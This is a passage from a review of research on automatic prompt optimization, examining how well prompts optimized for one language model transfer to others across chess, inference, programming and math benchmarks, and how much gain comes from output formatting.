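Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) came to a more negative conclusion in *Beyond the Answer*: prompts optimized on one model did not reliably beat hand-written prompts on other models. They used a simplified version of GEPA to optimize prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for two tasks. One was algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof, and the other was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then tested the prompts on three other models against two hand-written prompts, one simple and one that included advice on reasoning step by step. They argue that the optimized prompts capture reasoning habits specific to DeepSeek.

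The paper does not give the number of test questions. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each benchmark probably had 36 questions. The table converts the scores to numbers of correct answers on that assumption.

| Model | Benchmark | GEPA's starting prompt | GEPA's final prompt | Better hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (source) | Algebra | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (source) | GPQA | 32 | 34 | 33 |
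| GPT-5.4-mini | Algebra | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | Algebra | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Algebra | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 29 | 29 | 30 |

On the three receiving models, the optimized prompt lost to the better hand-written one by one question in three of six cases, tied in two, and won by four questions in one. Even on DeepSeek, it won by only one question on each benchmark. These differences are too small to show that the prompts depend on behavior specific to DeepSeek.

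The optimized prompts did not lower any score when compared with GEPA's own starting prompt, which was also the baseline in the GPT-4.1 Mini test. They raised the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GLM 5 on both benchmarks and made no difference to Claude's. The native gains might also include overfitting to the examples, since Pandey and colleagues describe no separate held-out set.

The hand-written algebra prompt is also a strange baseline. It has a section called "Handling False Statements" that closely resembles one in GEPA's final prompt, and it recommends several of the same Lean commands. GEPA's starting prompt has no such section, and the paper describes it as added by the optimization. The team may have borrowed from GEPA's output when writing the prompt by hand. If so, the comparison is partly between two versions of the same advice, and a near tie is unsurprising.

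Much of the optimized algebra prompt consists of facts about Lean, such as that one command for solving linear inequalities fails on complex numbers, so it does not read like a description of DeepSeek's peculiarities either. A model that has already learned these facts would gain little from having them in its prompt, whichever company made it.

### GRACE: gains that shrink on other models

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of poor transfer, with test sets of 95 to 400 items per task. Its optimizer, GRACE, gives a language model three successes and three failures and instructs it to write a revised prompt that fixes the failures without losing what worked. It keeps the revision only if the validation score rises. After five rejections in a row, it has the model shorten the prompt and replace details about particular cases with more general advice.

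They optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five difficult reasoning tasks and tried them unchanged on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They also ran GRACE directly on GPT-4.1. These are the gains over the original task instructions:

| Task | Native gain on DeepSeek-V3 | Same prompts on Llama 3.3 | Same prompts on GPT-4.1 | GRACE run on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 31.50 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 51.50 |
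| Classifying translation errors | 18.58 | 2.86 | 7.85 | 12.14 |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 9.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| Recommending films | 18.57 | 23.57 | 17.14 | 22.14 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 5.30 | 6.75 | −4.50 | 9.50 |
| Average | 16.68 | 7.24 | 5.90 | 19.48 |

(The paper gives two different baselines for DeepSeek-V3 on the shapes task, 62.5% and 65.5%. The gain here uses 65.5%, which fits the published average.)

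On GPT-4.1, the transferred prompts provided only 30% of the gain from running GRACE on that model, compared with about three quarters of the corresponding gain for GEPA's prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini. The transferred prompts averaged 80.2%, less than all four rival optimizers that Shi and colleagues ran directly on GPT-4.1 (82.6% to 89.5%). GEPA's prompts had outscored the rivals run directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

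As with GEPA, one task has a large effect on the average. On naming shapes, running GRACE directly on GPT-4.1 gained 51.5 points, while the transferred prompt gained 9. Without this task, the transferred prompts provide about 45% of the available gain, still much less than GEPA's transferred prompts did. Some of the drop from DeepSeek-V3 to the other models may be due to selection, because Shi and colleagues tested their best validation prompts and reported the best test result, which favors prompts that scored well on DeepSeek-V3 by chance.

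### What could explain the difference

The starting prompt is one likely cause. GEPA's starting prompt for the second search gave GPT-4.1 Mini only the names of the inputs and output, with no information about what the first search had done. That information would help almost any model. GRACE began with instructions that already stated the task, and Pandey and colleagues compared GEPA's prompts with detailed advice. Running GEPA twice on the same models, once from a bare prompt and once from a good hand-written one, would show how much of the transferred gain comes from filling in missing information.

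The type of task probably matters too. Prompts optimized on Qwen3-8B gave GPT-4.1 Mini 89% of the gain on HotpotQA that it got from running GEPA on it directly, and 72% on PUPA. The share was only 33% on AIME and 19% on LiveBench-Math. A math problem has no hidden pipeline to explain, so the prompt can mostly just give advice about reasoning, and which advice helps depends on the mistakes the model tends to make. But there were so few math problems that this pattern could be partly chance.

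Some of GRACE's results fit this explanation. Its film prompt transferred well to both models, and raised Llama's score by more than DeepSeek's. PE2's prompt for a similar task lists things to compare, such as genre, director and release period, and any model can use such a list. It is less clear why the prompt for naming shapes transferred so badly. Perhaps each model misreads the drawing commands in its own way and needs different corrections.

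The two sets of prompts in *APO-DD* provide further evidence. The optimizer had revised the task instructions in the set that carried over to Gemma-4-12B, while in the set that mostly did not, it had revised how the prompt laid out the chat log and explained that layout. A good description of the task seems to carry over more easily than a layout that happens to suit one model.

Prompts may also transfer badly because they accumulate narrow details. Shi and colleagues observed that revisions based on errors add more and more rules about particular cases, which GRACE's compression step is meant to remove. GRACE's prompts kept 43% of their native gain on Llama and 35% on GPT-4.1, while prompts from PromptAgent, a rival optimizer without a compression step, kept 18% and 20%. This fits the idea that general wording transfers better, but the two optimizers also differ in other ways. Length alone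 does not seem to be the problem, since GEPA's search prompt is long and most of it applies to any model.

Finally, the receiving model has to be able to use the prompt's advice. GEPA's prompts went from a small model to a stronger one. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) includes a transfer in the other direction, on correcting grammar with as few changes as possible. Its score, out of 100, gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections than to finding every error. A prompt optimized on Google's Gemini raised Claude's score slightly, from 57.56 to 58.36, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 50.74 to 23.64, because Qwen3-8B then missed most of the errors. A prompt optimized on Qwen3-8B itself raised its score to 52.28. One possible reason is that the larger models tend to change too much and benefit from being held back, while Qwen3-8B took the same warnings too far. *Benchmarking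 Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found mixed results across many pairs of models, so the direction of transfer does not always determine whether it works.

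## Many models tested at once: chess puzzles and text inference

A prompt may fail to help another model because the prompt is too specific or because that model is hard to help. As with adversarial suffixes, distinguishing these cases requires testing several source models and several receiving models on the same items. Three studies from 2026 did this with readable prompts. Nearly two thirds of the transfers raised the score in the studies on chess puzzles and programming, but the average transfer lowered it in the study on text inference.

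### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, 559 for optimization and 559 for testing. The model gets the position as text with a list of every legal move and must return one move. A puzzle takes one to five moves and counts as solved only if the model finds all of them. The baseline prompt is "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

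The researchers ran six optimizers on eight models, three times each. One optimizer could not run on Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of legal moves and writes no text. BootstrapFewShot and a random-search version of it add only solved positions to the prompt. COPRO rewrites only the instruction. GEPA mostly writes advice based on the model's mistakes, and MIPROv2 and SIMBA can add both advice and solved positions. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the revisions for the optimizers that need a model to write them.

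The table shows accuracy with the baseline prompt and the native gains in points, averaged over three runs. One puzzle is worth 0.18 points.

| Model | Baseline prompt | GEPA (mostly advice) | BootstrapFewShot (only solved positions) | Best of the six optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | −0.18 | −0.83 | +0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | +2.03 | +0.60 | +2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | +1.97 | +1.01 | +1.97 |
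| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | +0.65 | −0.54 | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | +1.79 | +0.06 | +1.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | +0.71 | +6.08 | +7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | −0.24 | −8.52 | none |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | +0.30 | −2.98 | +0.84 |

Only Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite had a statistically significant gain with any optimizer. GEPA's prompts made small differences, mostly improvements. Putting solved positions in the prompt raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5, even though the optimizer had built that prompt for Luna. One possible reason is that examples that show only the move may discourage a model from working out its answer. That would affect Luna and Muse, which write over a thousand tokens per move on average, more than Flash Lite, which writes about 14. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek writes only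 about 13 tokens and the solved positions didn't help it.

### Which chess prompts carried over

For the transfer grid, the researchers ran each model's best prompt unchanged on the seven other models. They left out Luna's because it was the baseline prompt. Of the 49 transfers from the remaining seven models, 31 raised the receiving model's accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

Jev's prompt was the only one that helped all seven other models. The gains ranged from 0.18 percentage points (one puzzle) to 3.10 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 14.49% to 17.59%. The best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.28%, and the paper's reported spread implies that no run on DeepSeek scored above about 16.7%. Jev's prompt therefore helped DeepSeek more than any prompt search on DeepSeek did. With the baseline prompt, Jev solves only half as many puzzles as DeepSeek,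 so a weaker model can be a useful source of prompts for a stronger one.

Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on the model it was optimized for, but it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. Prompts from the other five source models lowered accuracy in 11 of 35 transfers.

The two prompts probably differed a lot in content. The reported means and spreads imply that Jev's prompt came from GEPA, whose prompts for Jev averaged about 3,000 characters. GEPA's prompts in this study combine chess advice with formatting rules and a role for the model. Flash Lite did best with SIMBA, whose prompts averaged 930 characters, 78% of them solved positions and 22% chess advice. The SIMBA prompt printed in the paper consists of the baseline instruction and three solved positions, with no explanation of the moves. Two prompts are too few to show that advice transfers better than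 examples, but solved positions also had the more erratic effects in the table above.

Jev may also be a good source because it can only choose legal moves. A search on Jev can't raise the score by fixing badly formatted answers, so its prompt must have improved the choice of move, and that kind of improvement can carry over to other models. With the baseline prompt, about 5% of Flash Lite's answers were illegal or unreadable, so some of its native gain could come from fixing a problem that most of the other models had less often.

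The receiving model also mattered. Qwen, Jev and DeepSeek gained significantly from their own prompts and from at least one other model's. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained significantly from another model's prompt, but this is weaker evidence because it gave identical answers in repeated runs and the researchers counted any nonzero difference as significant. GPT-4o Mini, Luna and Muse did not gain significantly from another model's prompt, but no optimizer had helped them significantly either, so little can be concluded about the prompts that failed on them.

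### Choosing prompts by their test scores

Lesort and colleagues chose each source model's prompt from as many as 18 runs, based on its score on the 559 test puzzles. This probably inflates the native gains, because a prompt can win partly by happening to suit those puzzles. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores of the three GEPA runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With that much variation, the best of many runs could beat the baseline prompt by a point or two even if no optimizer had any effect. The researchers ran the selected prompts three more times for the grid, but on the same puzzles, so the bias remains.

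The effect on transferred gains is harder to predict. If a prompt was selected because its advice suits the particular tactics in the test set, its scores will be slightly too high on every model. If it was selected because a few of the source model's uncertain answers happened to be right, most of that gain will not transfer, and the prompt will look more specific to the source model than it is. Selecting prompts on the training puzzles would have avoided both problems. The researchers could also repeat the grid on new Lichess puzzles.

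### From puzzles to games

The study also tested whether better puzzle-solving led to better play. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen played against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, from ten starting positions. Each model played each position three times with the baseline prompt and three times with the optimized one, making at most ten moves per game. The researchers measured how much worse each of the model's moves was than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn.

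The average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, from 4,608 to 4,517 for DeepSeek and from 7,094 to 7,030 for Qwen, but none of these changes was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the prompts had no effect on play, because a few disastrous moves dominate the averages for DeepSeek and Qwen. For comparison, losing a queen counts as a loss of about 900. DeepSeek's median loss fell from 47 to 33 and Qwen's from 71 to 48. DeepSeek lost 6 of 30 games by checkmate instead of 9, and Qwen lost 9 instead of 14, though differences this small could be chance. Flash Lite had the largest puzzle gain, but its median loss stayed at 8 and its attempts at illegal moves rose from 5 to 10.

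A prompt can transfer between models and still be specific to one kind of position. Puzzles have a tactic to find, but most positions from a standard opening don't. Advice to look first at checks and captures could therefore help many models with puzzles while doing little for their play in quiet positions.

### Eleven models on text inference

Chlenski and colleagues tested more model pairs and got a more negative result. They ran GEPA separately on each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then tried every model's prompt on all the others. The task came from ANLI, a set of questions about whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. The 110 transfers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, or five to six more wrong answers on the 400 test items. The researchers describe transfer as mostly neutral or negative.

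The grid was also asymmetric. With a transferred prompt, a receiving model gave the same answer as with its own baseline prompt on an average of 90.4% of the items, so about 38 answers out of 400 changed. The benefits and harms of these changes mostly cancelled, leaving a net loss of five to six correct answers. A typical transfer can therefore have turned at most about 16 wrong answers into right ones and at most about 22 right answers into wrong ones.

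A related experiment suggests why. The researchers gave ten varied prompts from a GEPA run on GPT-4.1 to all 11 models and measured how far each prompt shifted each model's leaning on each item. For the average pair of models, one model's shifts accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the other's. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers shared 84% of their variation, the shifts shared only about 9%. If the same new wording shifts different items in different models, there is no particular reason to expect a prompt selected for fixing one model's errors to fix another's.

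These percentages are probably somewhat too low for the commercial models. Their interfaces return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so 13.5% to 51% of the scores for the three ANLI answers were missing, depending on the model. The team filled the gaps with an arbitrary low value, which can distort the shifts. The accuracy grid should be less affected, since accuracy depends mainly on the most likely answer.

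The paper also tests whether a transferred prompt pulls the receiving model toward the source model's answers. It correlates the gap between the two models' baseline leanings on each item with the shift that the source's prompt causes in the receiving model. Averaged over source models, the correlation is 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B and close to zero for GPT-4o. A high correlation is only weak evidence that the prompt carries over some of the source model's behavior, because the formula subtracts the receiving model's baseline leaning from both quantities. A prompt that merely made an overconfident model less confident on every item could also produce a positive correlation.

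Some of the difference from chess may come from the baseline prompt and the length of the search. The ANLI baseline already included an instruction to choose among the three answers, while the chess baseline contained no advice on how to find a move. GEPA also had a budget of about 3,400 scored attempts in the chess study, whereas the ANLI runs had 20 steps with 20 examples each. A short search that starts from an adequate prompt may find few improvements worth transferring.

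### Short advice for programming tasks

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) used four small models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 4. Each can answer directly or reason at length first. They collected problems on which reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each change, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into advice that added about 56 tokens to the prompt on average. The advice for predicting runtime errors, for instance, is to trace the program on the actual input and report the first operation that fails. The aim was to get some of the benefit of reasoning without generating the reasoning, so the models answered directly in the transfer tests.

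These are the average gains over the original task prompt, in points:

| Task | Model's own prompt | Another model's prompt | Transfers that helped | Transfers that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a runtime error | 6.0 | 4.4 | 48 of 60 | 9 |
| Writing programs | 3.6 | 2.7 | 34 of 48 | 9 |
| Finding an input that fits an output | 3.5 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 | 25 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 | 25 |
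| All four | 3.5 | 1.3 | 148 of 228 | 68 |

Prompt selection was cleaner here than in the chess study because the researchers chose the prompts on validation items and measured the gains on others. For programming tasks, they built the prompts from newer problems and tested them on older collections, so the gain held on different problems as well as different models. But the 228 results come from only 12 ordered pairs of models, tested repeatedly on different sets of problems, so they amount to far fewer than 228 independent trials.

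On two tasks, other models' prompts provided about three quarters of the gain from a model's own prompt. On the other two, the median transfer was slightly positive, but a minority of large losses made the average negative. Faisal and colleagues suggest that concrete checks, such as whether an operation accepts a given type of data, are easier to reuse than a strategy that suits one model. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

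They also tested whether prompts transfer because models make the same mistakes. Prompts moved from model A to model B corrected B's answers to 21.3% of the questions both models had got wrong and 47.3% of those only B had got wrong. If transfer worked by correcting shared errors, the first figure should be higher. The overlap between two models' failures also hardly predicted the size of the gain.

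The rescue rates overstate the prompts' effect. The models answered each question once, with some randomness, so B would have got some of its failed questions right on a second try with the original prompt. This is especially likely for the questions A could solve, since they are probably easier. Rerunning the original prompt would show how many rescues to expect by chance. It is still reasonable to conclude that shared failures do not explain transfer, because prompts can help in one direction and hurt in the other even when two models have similar failures. Prompts from the larger Gemma model raised the smaller one's score by 4.2 points on average, while prompts from the smaller model lowered the larger one's by 2.4.

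### Does transfer show that a prompt has not memorized quirks?

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats successful transfer as evidence that its prompts capture general strategies. Its optimizer, CMVF, improves the prompt of a model that answers questions about images. When that model fails, a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, describes what in the image is relevant to the question, without seeing the first model's answer or the correct one. The second model then compares these descriptions with the errors, summarizes what the first model tends to overlook and rewrites the prompt. For charts, the new prompt tells the first model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values.

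The researchers reasoned that if CMVF had only learned the quirks of one model, its prompts would fail on another. The three transferred prompts beat TextGrad's on Qwen3.5-4B. The table compares them with the results of methods run directly on that model.

| Prompt used on Qwen3.5-4B | Optimized on | Average accuracy, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Qwen3.5-4B | 70.3% |
| CMVF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5% |
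| CMVF without access to the images | Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9% |
| DSPy | Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0% |
| CMVF | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1% |
| CMVF | Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1% |
| CMVF | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% |

The paper compares the transferred prompts with TextGrad's, but DSPy, another competing method, did better than one of the transferred prompts and about as well as a second. TextGrad was also a weak baseline on TextVQA, a benchmark largely about reading text in pictures. Its printed prompt for that benchmark tells the model to ignore any text it cannot verify by looking. The paper gives no score for the plain starting prompt.

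Even in the paper's own comparison, much of the benefit did not transfer. CMVF run directly on Qwen3.5-4B beat TextGrad by 4.7 points, while the transferred prompts kept between a quarter and three fifths of that lead. This is evidence that the prompts contain more than quirks of their source models, and it is compatible with a mixture of general advice and advice that suits one model.

Qwen3.5-9B wrote all of the CMVF prompts, and the only receiving model was its smaller relative, so the prompts may also have transferred because that model responds unusually well to Qwen3.5-9B's wording. Using LLaVA and Phi as receiving models, or a writer from another company, would test this. The older Qwen model was the worst of the three sources, so sharing the Qwen name did not help there. The chart advice does look useful for any model that reads charts, but the evidence for that comes more from the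 advice itself than from the transfer scores.

### How common positive transfer is

Transfer raised the receiving model's score in 63% of cases in the chess study and 65% in the programming study, and lowered it in 33% and 30%. These rates depend on the models, the tasks and how good the baseline prompt was, so they are not general. On ANLI, transfer slightly lowered scores on average. Optimized prompts therefore often help other models, but the gains are small and there is a substantial risk of doing worse than the plain prompt.

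A large gain on the model a prompt was optimized for doesn't mean the prompt will transfer to other models, as Flash Lite's chess prompt shows. The prompt's content seems to matter more. Specific advice about the task transferred best in the programming study and probably in the chess study. Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs can make it transfer less well. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as each source model allowed, then tested every shortened prompt on the five other models. One prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five, while prompts that kept more of their structure did better. The programming advice was also short, but it supplemented a complete description of the task.

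Whether a prompt works on another model also depends on which models are involved, but neither size nor manufacturer reliably predicts the result. Jev's chess prompt helped stronger models from several companies, while on the programming tasks the larger Gemma model was the better source for the smaller one. Benjamin Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus found that his best forecasting prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked well on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. He considers this pattern tentative. DeepSeek-R1 had not improved when he ran an optimizer on it directly either, so the prompts may have failed there more because of that model than because of the change of company.

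## Gains that come from the output format

GEPA's chess prompts mixed formatting rules with advice on play, and in some other studies the format accounts for most of the gain. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model gave the correct answer, 91, but its answer sentence also contained the number 10. The scoring program takes the last number in a response, so it marked the answer wrong. An optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, and the model's new response, which again gave 91, was marked correct.

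### Six optimizers on four tasks

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers, including APE, OPRO, Promptbreeder and one of their own, on Claude Haiku 4.5, three times each on four tasks. Each optimizer tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the team tested the best prompt on 100 held-out questions. They repeated the experiment on Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite. The table shows the baseline scores and the gains in points, averaged over the three runs.

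| Task | Haiku: baseline | Average gain | Best optimizer | Nova Lite: baseline | Average gain | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | +4.8 | +6.8 | 70.7 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 | 80.4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | −0.8 | +0.7 | 64.6 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| XSum | 76.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 73.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The title's comparison to a coin refers to the 72 Haiku runs, 49% of which scored below the baseline prompt. The paper's conclusion applies that figure to the three tasks where optimization failed, but it covers all four. On HelpSteer2, all six optimizers beat the baseline on average. If no individual run there fell below the baseline, 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did. The result depended heavily on the task, so the coin comparison doesn't fit.

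HelpSteer2 requires the model to evaluate a response against a rubric and return the result as JSON, a format that programs can read. Haiku can do this but writes ordinary prose by default. The three optimizers that scored above 74 all found prompts with the same structure. The other tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps when a model can produce a required format but doesn't do so by default.

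This is a plausible reading of the prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often Haiku's answers had the right format before and after. A rubric also guides the evaluation, so some of the 6.8 points may come from better judgments. This reading also doesn't explain why only one of the six optimizers beat the baseline on HelpSteer2 with Nova Lite. Nova Lite may already have used the format, or the prompts may have failed to elicit it.

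The team used these results to design a test of whether a better prompt could raise the score. The user writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts and scores them and the baseline prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate beats the baseline by more than 2 points, the user runs an optimizer. Otherwise, the user keeps the baseline. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

### How well the short test predicts other results

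Zhang and colleagues report that the test perfectly separates HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks on Haiku, but they derived the rule from those same four tasks. Even on these tasks, the margin is small. APE works much like the test, and its HelpSteer2 prompts gained only 1.3 points on held-out questions.

In a later study, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on two open models that reason before they answer. SkillOpt edits a page of written advice placed before the question. The study reports how much each winning text gained on the 50 to 100 questions used to select it and on 250 or 500 new ones. Although these were full searches, the results allow an outside check of whether a lead of more than 2 points on the selection questions predicted a gain on new ones.

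| Model | Task | Optimizer | Gain on selection questions | Gain on test questions | Rule correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 | Yes |
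| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 | No |

GEPA's selection gains use a composite score, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with the test gains. The rule is right in six of eight cases, including all three where it calls for not optimizing. Both errors are among the five cases where it calls for optimizing, and one is wrong by a wide margin.

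With only 20 questions, false alarms should be more common. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how much better the best of k candidates will look by luck alone, when none is truly better than the baseline:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in score between two prompts. The smallest σ in their four DeepSeek runs was 18 points. With that σ, the best of 15 candidates on 20 questions would seem about 9 points better than the baseline from luck alone. In their simulations, the typical gain from luck was 56% to 75% of what the formula gives, which would still be 5 to 7 points. For luck to stay under the 2-point threshold, σ would have to be only about 5 points. That may be possible when a judge gives finely graded scores, but not when answers are marked right or wrong.

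In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested a version of APE's search that picks the winning prompt on a small validation set. On IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions about form, the search budget implies that about 20 candidate prompts were scored on 30 questions. The winning prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on those questions but 51.5% on the test, compared with 48.1% for the baseline. Part of the gap between the winning prompt's two scores may be because the 30 questions were easier than the test. Scoring the baseline on the same 30 questions would correct for this.

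Chen's results also suggest that output format explains only part of the room for improvement. On the version of HotpotQA with several search steps, the same simple search raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 36.1% to 59.0%, while GEPA reached 65.0%. GEPA's prompts had helped on this task largely by explaining what the first search step had done. GEPA also led on LiveBench-Math, but the simple search did better on IFBench and two other benchmarks.

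Yang and Li (2026) argue in *Compile as Hypothesis* that a model can fall short because it lacks knowledge, has too little space for the answer, or makes errors of format or protocol, and that prompts can fix only the last. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, five methods all scored between 85% and 87%, no better than the baseline. When responses were cut off at 150 tokens, every method stayed near 15%. These results support the advice to look for a format problem first.

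However, a gain may exist even if one search doesn't find it. On a financial-analysis task with GPT-6, Yang and Li found no gain with one optimizer and a gain of 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, with another, GEPA. (The two scores they print differ by 0.19.) They attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 to rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the scoring program's feedback, such as a fixed template for the summary, and the rest to better instructions for the task.

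### Answer conventions on MATH-500

Giummarra and colleagues' baseline prompt for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, asked the model to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that marks it for the scorer. The scorer extracts the boxed answer, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. It accepts many equivalent forms, but not all.

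GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash consists mostly of rules about how to write the answer. The model should output only the boxed answer, keep exact values such as 12π instead of 37.7, and put multiple-choice letters in parentheses, as in the reference answers. A few lines are about mathematics, including a reminder that z = c describes a plane in cylindrical coordinates.

With this prompt, DeepSeek's score rose from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 held-out problems. Its average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, and the average response took 30% less time. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, and the researchers inspected all 22 of these changes.

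In six of the 18 cases, the original answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference but did not match the format the scorer accepted, for instance 106 without a degree sign. In the other 12, the model reached its 4,096-token limit and returned no visible output. The audit found no case where the new prompt had corrected demonstrably wrong reasoning, although nobody could inspect the reasoning behind the 12 empty responses. Three of the four losses were also missing or cut-off answers.

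The model ran out of tokens before writing any prose in the 12 empty responses, so they aren't strictly a format problem. The paper credits the rule against explanatory prose for the improvement, but that can't be the whole reason. The prompt presumably shortened the hidden reasoning as well. This qualifies Yang and Li's claim that prompts can't make up for a lack of space. With a limit of 150 tokens, there was probably no room for any working, but with 4,096, a shorter attempt could finish.

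Qwen3.8-27B improved more, from 82.8% to 90.4%, with a prompt from its own GEPA search. Twenty-two answers became right and three became wrong, and 15 of the net 19 extra correct answers were in intermediate algebra. That prompt also includes instructions to box the answer in exact form and to avoid exhaustive searches and loops. Outputs were about 30% shorter on average. The paper has no audit of Qwen's answers like the one for DeepSeek's, so the gain could come from fewer unfinished attempts, better formatting or better mathematics. In an earlier run of the whole Qwen experiment, the score rose from 80.4% to 85.2%, a gain of 12 answers. However, 14 fewer requests failed with the optimized prompt, which could account for the entire gain.

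GEPA did not improve either model on HotpotQA, which in this test meant answering questions from ten supplied paragraphs. The one-line baseline already specified a short answer. SkillOpt's advice for DeepSeek was to include qualifiers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". DeepSeek's answers grew longer and its score dropped 6.2 points, although many of the longer answers were probably just as correct.

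### A format mismatch in ESPO

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, describe an optimizer that looks at all the training errors at once, where GEPA looks at a few. A language model sorts the errors into three to seven patterns and rewrites the prompt in four different ways. The program then draws repeated random samples from the 30 validation examples and keeps the candidate that wins most often. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

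| Model | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0% | 35.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 14B | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen3's 76-point jump to a mismatch in output format that ESPO's diagnosis had identified. Other explanations seem unlikely, since a short instruction won't teach a model arithmetic. Gemma and Mistral already did well with the same starting prompt, so they had almost nothing to gain. Haiku's jump looks like Qwen3's and may have the same cause.

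The size of the gain also depends on the deliberately weak starting prompts. For each benchmark, the team tried a small pool of prompts and started from the one with the lowest accuracy. The starting prompt for PUPA, the privacy benchmark, told the model to refuse to answer. In a separate comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team started from competent prompts that described the task, the output format and one or two known pitfalls. ESPO raised the average over seven benchmarks from 31.1% to 74.7% when it started from the weak prompts, and from 62.6% to 75.9% when it started from the competent ones. Anyone who wrote a reasonable prompt could therefore have gained about 31 of the 44 points that ESPO added to the weak ones.

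GEPA's low score on Qwen3 may come from a prompt that was optimized for a different model. The paper says that every optimizer ran from scratch on every model. But on four of the seven benchmarks, GEPA's prompts for Qwen3, Gemma and Mistral have exactly the same lengths as its prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GSM8K prompt, for example, is 660 characters long for all four models. If the text is also the same, then a prompt that raised Sonnet to 96.8% left Qwen3 at 35.4%, which would show that an instruction that fixes one model's output format can fail to fix another's.

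### Usable answers and better answers

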